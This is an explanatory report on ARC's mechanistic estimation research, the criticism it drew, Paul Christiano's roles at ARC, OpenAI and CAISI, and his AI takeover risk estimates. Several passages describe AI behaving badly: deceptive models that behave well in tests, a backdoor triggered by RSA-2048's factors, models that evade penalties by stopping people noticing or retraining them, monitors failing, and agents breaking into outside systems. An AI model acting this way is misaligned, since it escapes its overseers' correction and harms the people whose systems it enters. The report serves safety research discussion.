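The experiments used ReLU itself. In networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times more efficient than sampling. With four layers they were 10 to 100 times more efficient, and with eight they became worse than sampling once K reached 4. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the current code spends most of its running time on minor operations that barely affect the count, so the gain in actual time may be smaller.

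The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers replaced the last ReLU with a test of whether a number exceeds 3, then estimated how often it does. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples takes, the algorithm had a typical error under 30% for probabilities near one in 570,000. That many samples would usually include no such event, and estimating from them would be less accurate than guessing zero.

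They also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the guarantees apply only to random weights and training makes the weights less random.

The main limit of the result is that it covers only random networks. These have no learned structure, so the estimator needs no advice, but a trained network may contain algorithms for planning or for recognizing a test, which the estimator would have to take into account. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step, handling what training adds, to be much harder. Even for random networks, nobody knew whether a mechanistic method could match sampling when the network is very deep, or when it is narrow and the required error is very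 small.

In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, Hilton, Robinson and colleagues (2026) described related methods for other problems, including counting the solutions to random logic formulas. The Alignment Research Center also started a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its estimators for random MLPs.

### Matolcsi's objections

The most detailed criticism of ARC's agenda came from David Matolcsi, who worked there as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in the plan. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he put the chance that the full agenda would work at about 0%, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. ARC had supported him in writing the posts and recommended them to readers in its own *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

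His biggest worry was about facts that have no explanation inside the model. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and the network contains no further explanation. But if ARC accepts this as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" in the same way, or it could miss a deceptive model. ARC also can't try to explain everything. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned about gravity. An algorithm that tried to connect the two could use all its computation rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the parts that matter for deception.

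Matolcsi had a separate objection to estimating rare events. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he used an old example of Christiano's, a model that behaves well until its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number that nobody can yet factor. Because random inputs would almost never contain those factors, even a perfect estimate of the risk would be so close to zero that training against it would probably change nothing.

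Hilton replied that the posts described the plan and its problems well, and that he shared several of the concerns. He thought the research was best justified by a more modest goal, a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks, which would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would require dealing with brute facts. Hilton agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them, because real models learn from real data. Hilton's later talk suggests a partial answer on RSA-2048. Testers might define a set of inputs by a property, such as containing the correct factors, without being able to produce one. Whether an estimator could use such a definition is an open question.

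Winer said in June 2026 that Matolcsi was criticizing an older agenda. Matolcsi's posts omit much of what ARC now considers central. In a 2026 comment on the posts, someone "back at ARC," evidently Christiano, explained what had changed. ARC had once expected to accept some logical facts, such as how much a queen is worth in chess, without explanation. It now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to take only facts about the training data as given. It also no longer plans to divide a limited budget among questions. The advice would describe the structure of the whole model, and the estimator would work out unimportant details by spending more time on them.

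This addresses the worry about wasted effort and makes ARC's claims easier to test, but it deals less convincingly with brute facts. Winer still lists real-world inputs among the things ARC needs to learn to handle, and the 2026 comment acknowledges that this part has received less attention. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

But he had said he would change his mind if one method explained several different trained networks doing different algorithmic tasks. The random-network paper does not meet this condition, because its networks are untrained. ARC has been studying suitable trained networks, and its *AlgZoo* presents a collection of them, the largest with 1,408 parameters, as challenging test cases for anyone who hopes to understand a network completely.

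## Christiano's return to ARC and his seat on OpenAI's board, 2026

Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in the summer of 2026. He announced the move in *Returning to ARC* (2026), writing that ARC's research agenda would be his main focus for the next six months. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano kept some of his work advising governments and AI developers, including one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee, a category for temporary and part-time staff.

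ARC is still tiny, listing five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations, Harshita Khera. Christiano is president, Khera is secretary and Kyle Scott is treasurer. Christiano also holds one of the three board seats, so only Buck Shlegeris and Ben Hoskin oversee him from outside the staff. He expected ARC to grow quickly and first advertised for a chief of staff, who would manage most things other than research, and an "automation lead," who would get AI models to do as much of ARC's technical work as possible.

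### Christiano's case for ARC

Christiano wrote that he was passing up many other options, and most of the post explains why. He starts with the usual way of fixing bad behavior, which is to create situations that penalize it and train the model on them. A model trained this way might learn to avoid penalties rather than to behave well. A powerful enough model could avoid them by stopping people from noticing what it did or from retraining it. A model with ambitious long-term goals would be more dangerous but might look better, because it would behave well in every test in order to be deployed widely.

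He put a 20–30% chance on existing methods of alignment and control breaking down before AI becomes "broadly superhuman." He later explained that by "breaking down" he meant that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a model without it taking over. Most current research could fail in one of these ways:

- Some researchers adjust training so that models behave well in new situations. Very capable models might learn to game their training however developers set it up.
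- Others build monitoring and controls. These could stop working once people cannot recognize harmful behavior even when someone points it out to them.
- Better tests could reveal that a model is misaligned, but developers might then have no good response except to slow down.

Christiano thought that slowing down would probably gain months or years rather than decades, and that a four-year delay was less likely than not. He expected that period to be chaotic, with too little human attention for new ideas, so he wanted some people to look for a different approach in advance.

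ARC's approach rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. If someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they tend to gather on one side of the table, the result may be surprising, but people have nearly always managed to explain such results eventually, well enough to predict them. Neural networks are the exception so far. Anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves a certain kind of math problem, but nobody can work out the rate from its weights. Christiano believes that networks are more complicated than other computations but not different in kind, and he thinks the first bet is very likely to succeed.

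The second bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Training is a search that finds complex behavior, and ARC hopes a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano gave this less than even odds. He took some encouragement from the history of mathematics, where people have explained thousands of phenomena by hand. But people also found those phenomena by hand, so it's not obvious how much this record applies to behavior that only a search over trillions of weights can find.

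Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. Those goals require explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that cannot be answered by sampling. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, and he thought very few other projects could compete with that. He also thought that if the agenda was going to fail, ARC had a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

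Readers asked how anyone would use an explanation that people cannot read. Christiano replied with the example of a chess program that sometimes decides not to play well. ARC's method would never report that the program had stopped trying, but it could estimate the program's chance of winning the current game. That estimate would drop, because the explanation has to include whatever makes the program play worse. Similarly, the method could estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong. This estimate should jump when a model starts trying to take over, unless the model could fool the investigators too. Christiano acknowledged that ARC still had philosophical work to do on that case.

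Another commenter doubted that anyone can find alignment in a model's computation, because alignment depends on what people want and on the situation. Asking about a future investigation partly avoids this problem, since people would do the judging, but they would still have to decide what counts as horribly wrong.

Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining those in AlgZoo, its collection of small trained models, would be a huge milestone.

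### Whether existing techniques can scale

The longest argument in the comments was over the 20–30% estimate. One commenter thought no current technique had a chance of working on much more powerful models. The commenter argued that most "alignment research" consists of building training environments loosely associated with good behavior, and that today's models behave about as expected if developers had trained them only to be useful. The commenter pointed to the recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. These seemed to happen at similar rates across developers that had invested very different amounts in alignment, and some went unnoticed for weeks.

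Christiano replied that he did count adjusting training environments as an existing technique, along with simple monitors that read a model's traffic. He thought these were more likely to help than the commenter did, and that developers could push them much harder. He also believed existing models would not take over, though he was unsure how long that would remain true. The commenter still considered the case for scaling them up very weak, but not impossible.

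If the commenter is right, the world needs a new approach even more than Christiano thinks, so the objection barely weakens the case for ARC. Christiano himself raised a more serious problem, which he called one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He thought it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that an AI takeover would happen anyway because developers applied them badly. In that case, improving how developers use those methods would help more than ARC's theory.

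### The OpenAI Foundation appointment

On September 9, 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Christiano was joining its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Christiano also became a non-voting observer on the board of the company, OpenAI Group PBC. Some press reports, including Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, wrongly called him a director of both the foundation and the company.

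The SSC has considerable power on paper. A memorandum between OpenAI and California's attorney general allows the committee to halt the release of a model even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Commenters quoted the memorandum in response to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano's announcement on the forum LessWrong. One commenter pointed out that most of the danger comes from training models and using them internally, before any release. Others doubted that the company would obey an order to halt a release.

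Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He now saw a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term." OpenAI had predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and his own guess ranged from several months to several years. The automated researchers could then improve their successors. Within six months, he wrote, this might produce more algorithmic progress than in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Developers were also training agents to get as much reward as possible, and recent incidents suggested that this could lead the agents to undermine human control.

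Christiano did not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make this risk acceptable, and he believed doing so would take coordination between governments. But he thought developers could do a lot on their own by slowing down when necessary, publishing evidence about their risks and working on shared standards. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion." He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior and results they can verify.

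Many commenters were unhappy. One of them, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, argued that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to act with less integrity, and that he was now committing not to speak frankly about AI companies. This commenter resigned from Constellation, an AI safety community where Christiano's views are influential. Another commenter thought it reasonable for some thoughtful people to give up their public voice to join powerful institutions, as long as others stay independent.

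A commenter also asked whether Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI in 2021. He had signed the company's standard agreement and had never said so publicly. He disputed the commenter's source on what the agreement meant in law and in practice, and said that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still held none. At least one person who had raised the issue found his explanation reasonable.

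### Three positions at once

Christiano now helps oversee OpenAI, advises the government body that tests OpenAI's models (CAISI), and runs a nonprofit that does research with OpenAI. To address the conflict with his government job, the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself at CAISI from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The recusal from evaluations keeps him from testing the models of OpenAI's competitors, but it also rules out much of what he originally joined the government to do.

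Criticism of this arrangement was fairly general. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported suspicions that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation, but said the appointment could strengthen OpenAI's safety work. It also reported that Christiano left the trust that helps oversee Anthropic when he joined the government in 2024, so he has given up a role at an AI company for this reason before. The article wrongly stated that he had left CAISI.

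A commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), described Christiano's roles at OpenAI and the Commerce Department as a possible conflict of interest and noted that the US government had not responded. It is weak evidence of wider concern, because it named no critics and mistakenly called him the head of CAISI.

ARC does not seem to have published a policy on its director's other positions, and his holding all three positions at once seems to have drawn no prominent criticism. The Foundation's recusal covers only his government work, not ARC's dealings with OpenAI.

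### The risk estimates and the call for a pause

In a footnote to his September statement, Christiano estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. By November he sounded considerably more worried. On November 10 he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public AI series in Toronto, and told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, according to Gibbs's *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (2026). Wilkins's *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"* (2026) quoted two more estimates from the lecture. Christiano gave another on Patel's podcast, published on November 16, and EconoTimes reported a longer-term one in *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026).

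| Date (2026) | What Christiano estimated | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| September 9 | Loss of control within one year | 4% |
| September 9 | Loss of control within three years | 15% |
| November 10 | Misalignment disrupting normal life within one year, through death, enslavement or collateral damage | "maybe 20 percent" |
| November 10 | AI takeover if developers build AI as fast as they can | about 50% |
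| November 16 | AI takeover within one year | nearer 10% than 1% |
| Mid-November | AI takeover within three years if AI companies take no proactive steps | near 50% |

Only the one-year takeover figures are easy to compare, because the others cover a broader range of harms or assume that developers take few precautions. Even with those figures, the change is hard to measure. Christiano told Patel that the risk was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk," but his earlier estimate of 4% would also fit that description, since it is closer in ratio to 10% than to 1%. Still, he had probably become more pessimistic. He told Patel that he had been thinking about this especially in the last few weeks, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. One of his reasons was that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced hundreds of mathematical results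 in about a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

In the same interview Christiano called on AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms "right now", until they can protect them from theft. He argued that if a company later wanted to slow down for safety, a rival that had stolen its models or methods could race ahead, and slowing down would achieve much less. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. He thought fixing this would take at least several months, and possibly 6 to 12. He admitted that few people shared his view, but thought a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

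Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI's board. Still, he had criticized OpenAI's security by name two months after joining, which is some evidence against the fear that he would keep quiet once on the board. Wilkins objected instead that someone who believes such warnings should not be helping to run an AI company. Christiano would presumably reply, as he did in September, that he can reduce the risk from inside. Whether he can depends on how the SSC uses its power, which outsiders have little way to judge.

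### The December counterexample

On December 4, 2026, ARC reported a setback in its research. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger version of the matching sampling principle (MSP), the conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does at least as well as random sampling. ARC's researchers had hoped to show that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better.

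Their measure was "cumulative squared error," which adds up an estimator's expected squared error at every computing budget. If a single sample has variance σ², the average of *t* samples has an expected squared error of σ²/*t*, so the total for sampling is

σ² (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …)

This sum grows very slowly, reaching about 14σ² after a million terms, but it has no upper limit. If an estimator's error falls only slightly faster, for example in proportion to 1/(*t* (ln *t*)²), its total error is finite. The stronger conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator with finite total error always exists. The gain would be small compared with ARC's best results on random networks, but it would apply to any computation that starts from a random input.

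ARC wanted this result because it has only an informal definition of "mechanistic." If a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by this measure, researchers might have found one by searching for any estimator that did. AI systems are much better at searches like this, where the target is purely mathematical. The test would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their points evenly instead of choosing them at random, often beat sampling in the same way without being mechanistic.

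An internal OpenAI model found the counterexample and the disproof, in what ARC called "a direct collaboration" between the two organizations. ARC's researchers had been working on the conjecture for about six months and were about to publish. The counterexample passes an input through many layers of random maps, each moving it from one state to another, and outputs which half of the possible states it ends in. ARC verified it with Lean, a program that checks proofs.

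Strictly speaking, the counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm looks up a piece of random data, not how much computation it does. Disproving the main version may require assuming that certain problems are hard to compute, but Hilton and colleagues consider that version very likely false. They also concluded that the counterexample is a fundamental obstacle, not a loophole in the conjecture's wording. They published their paper in roughly its original form and left the explanation of the counterexample to a short summary by GPT-6 Astra, which the model can use to reproduce one.

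The counterexample does not refute the MSP, since an estimator that cannot beat sampling can still match it. ARC's earlier estimators for random logic formulas, products of large random arrays and chains of linear operations also still beat sampling by this measure. ARC considers the counterexample only a small piece of evidence against the MSP and ARC's wider agenda. That seems fair, but ARC has lost a promising way to make its central conjecture precise. Until it finds another, people outside ARC will find it harder to tell whether the agenda is failing, which Christiano had hoped to learn within 6 to 12 months.

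ARC's staff and visitors worked on this for about one person-year in total. Hilton and colleagues called that a strategic mistake even given what they knew at the time, because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for models that are even better at technical problems.

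The collaboration is also a concrete example of the gap in Christiano's recusals. OpenAI gave ARC help from an unreleased model while Christiano, ARC's director, sat on the committee that oversees OpenAI's safety. Nothing suggests that this influenced his work on the committee, and in this case the model helped disprove ARC's own conjecture. But if ARC comes to rely on such models for its research, he will be overseeing a company that his organization depends on.
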